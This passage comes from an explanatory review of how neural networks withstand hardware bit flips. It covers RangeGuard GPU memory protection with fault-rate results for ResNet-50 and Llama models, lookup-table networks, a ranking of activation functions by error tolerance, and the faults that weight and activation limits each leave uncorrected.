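If a flip turns a weight of 0.1 into 3.4 × 10^37, the label changes from the lowest range to the highest. The controller corrects the label and returns 0.5. If the flip turns 0.1 into 1.6, the label stays the same and the error goes uncorrected. Sign flips also go uncorrected, because these labels depend only on the exponent.

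The 16 check bits equal 6.25% of the data's size, which GPU memory already sets aside for error correction, so RangeGuard needs no additional storage. It gives up exact correction, but the controller can keep ordinary error correction for data that must be exact. The larger of the two designs needs about 87,600 transistors. In a simulated GPU, the extra read delay reduced instructions per cycle by 0.008%.

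Labels are much shorter than the numbers they describe, so the same check bits can cover larger errors. One design repairs a fault that corrupts up to 32 neighbouring bits, and the other repairs two such faults in the same block. The study's baseline, modelled on recent GPU memory, detects nearly all 32-bit faults but can correct almost none.

The team simulated a mixture of single flips and larger clusters in weights and in activations held in memory, with 100 runs for each fault rate.

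| Model (BF16) | Accuracy drops sharply without protection | Accuracy stays near normal with RangeGuard |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Around 10^-8 | Up to 10^-7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Around 10^-10 | Up to 10^-7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Around 10^-10 | Up to 10^-6 |

The team concludes that language models can be much more fragile than image classifiers, but part of the difference may come from the amount of data exposed to faults. The Llama-3.2-1B test involved about 156 billion activations and one billion parameters, so the same fault rate produced far more bit flips than in a small classifier, and nearly all of them were in activations. The study did not compare RangeGuard's accuracy under faults with that of Ranger or any bounded activation function.

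### Lookup tables and a ranking of activation functions

Bacellar and colleagues go furthest by removing numerical weights entirely. Each neuron in their preferred network is a lookup table that uses K binary inputs as an address and returns the bit stored there. With six inputs, the table has 64 entries, and a flipped entry changes the output for only one input pattern, whereas a corrupted weight affects every input for which its feature is nonzero.

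The team argues that larger tables reduce the harm per flip exponentially, but larger tables also contain exponentially more bits that can flip. A neuron reads one bit for each input, so its output is wrong with probability p whatever the table's size. The more important advantage is that a wrong output can only be a 0 instead of a 1, or the reverse. This holds in the last layer too, where the network counts the ones for each class, so one flipped entry can change a class's score by at most one, while a conventional classifier has no such limit on its final scores.

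The lookup networks lost about 2% accuracy with 10% of the bits flipped, and about 8% with 20% flipped. Conventional convolutional networks had already fallen to chance accuracy with 1% flipped. Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that lookup tables alone can replace large convolutional networks or transformers.

Their theory ranks activation functions by how well they withstand large errors:

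1. Step functions and very steep sigmoids
2. Tanh and the ordinary sigmoid
3. Very shallow sigmoids
4. ReLU

The analysis assumes that bits flip independently and only in parameters. Its formula for floating-point weights leaves out infinity and NaN. Ranking step functions first is justified only if most sums are far from zero.

Shallow sigmoids rank third because their curve is approximated as a straight line, which makes the error appear unlimited. The approximation fails for huge errors because the output of even a very shallow sigmoid stays between 0 and 1.

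Whether a step function or a sigmoid absorbs an error better depends on the error's size. If the correct sum is 2 and an error lowers it to 1, the step function's output doesn't change, while the sigmoid's falls by 0.15. If the correct sum is -2 and an error makes it enormous, the step function's output changes by 1 and the sigmoid's by 0.88. Step functions are therefore better at absorbing moderate errors, but not the huge ones that follow a flip in the top exponent bit. For those, the theory supports only ranking bounded functions above ReLU.

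The team's tests on small networks, described earlier, ranked ReLU, the ordinary bounded functions and step functions in the predicted order. But the tests did not separate huge errors from moderate ones, so they can't show whether step functions did best for the reason the theory gives.

### Faults that each kind of limit misses

Limits on weights have no effect on neuron faults. If a bit flip turns an activation into 10^37, the next layer receives that value even if every weight is correct. RangeGuard protects activations while they are in memory, but it can't correct an arithmetic error, because the controller calculates the label from the wrong result and treats that result as correct.

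Limiting the weights leaves an error that grows with the input, even when the fault is in a weight. If tanh limits a corrupted weight to 1 and the input is 100, the weighted sum can still be wrong by about 100, and ReLU passes on the full error if it is positive. A bounded activation function would limit this remaining error. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh did not test weight limits and bounded activation functions together.

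Limiting activations leaves the corrupted weight unchanged. Applying tanh when reading the weights doesn't repair the stored copy either, but it brings the corrupted weight closer to its correct value before the multiplication. The neuron can then still respond to its other inputs, instead of outputting its maximum whenever the corrupted weight has a positive input.
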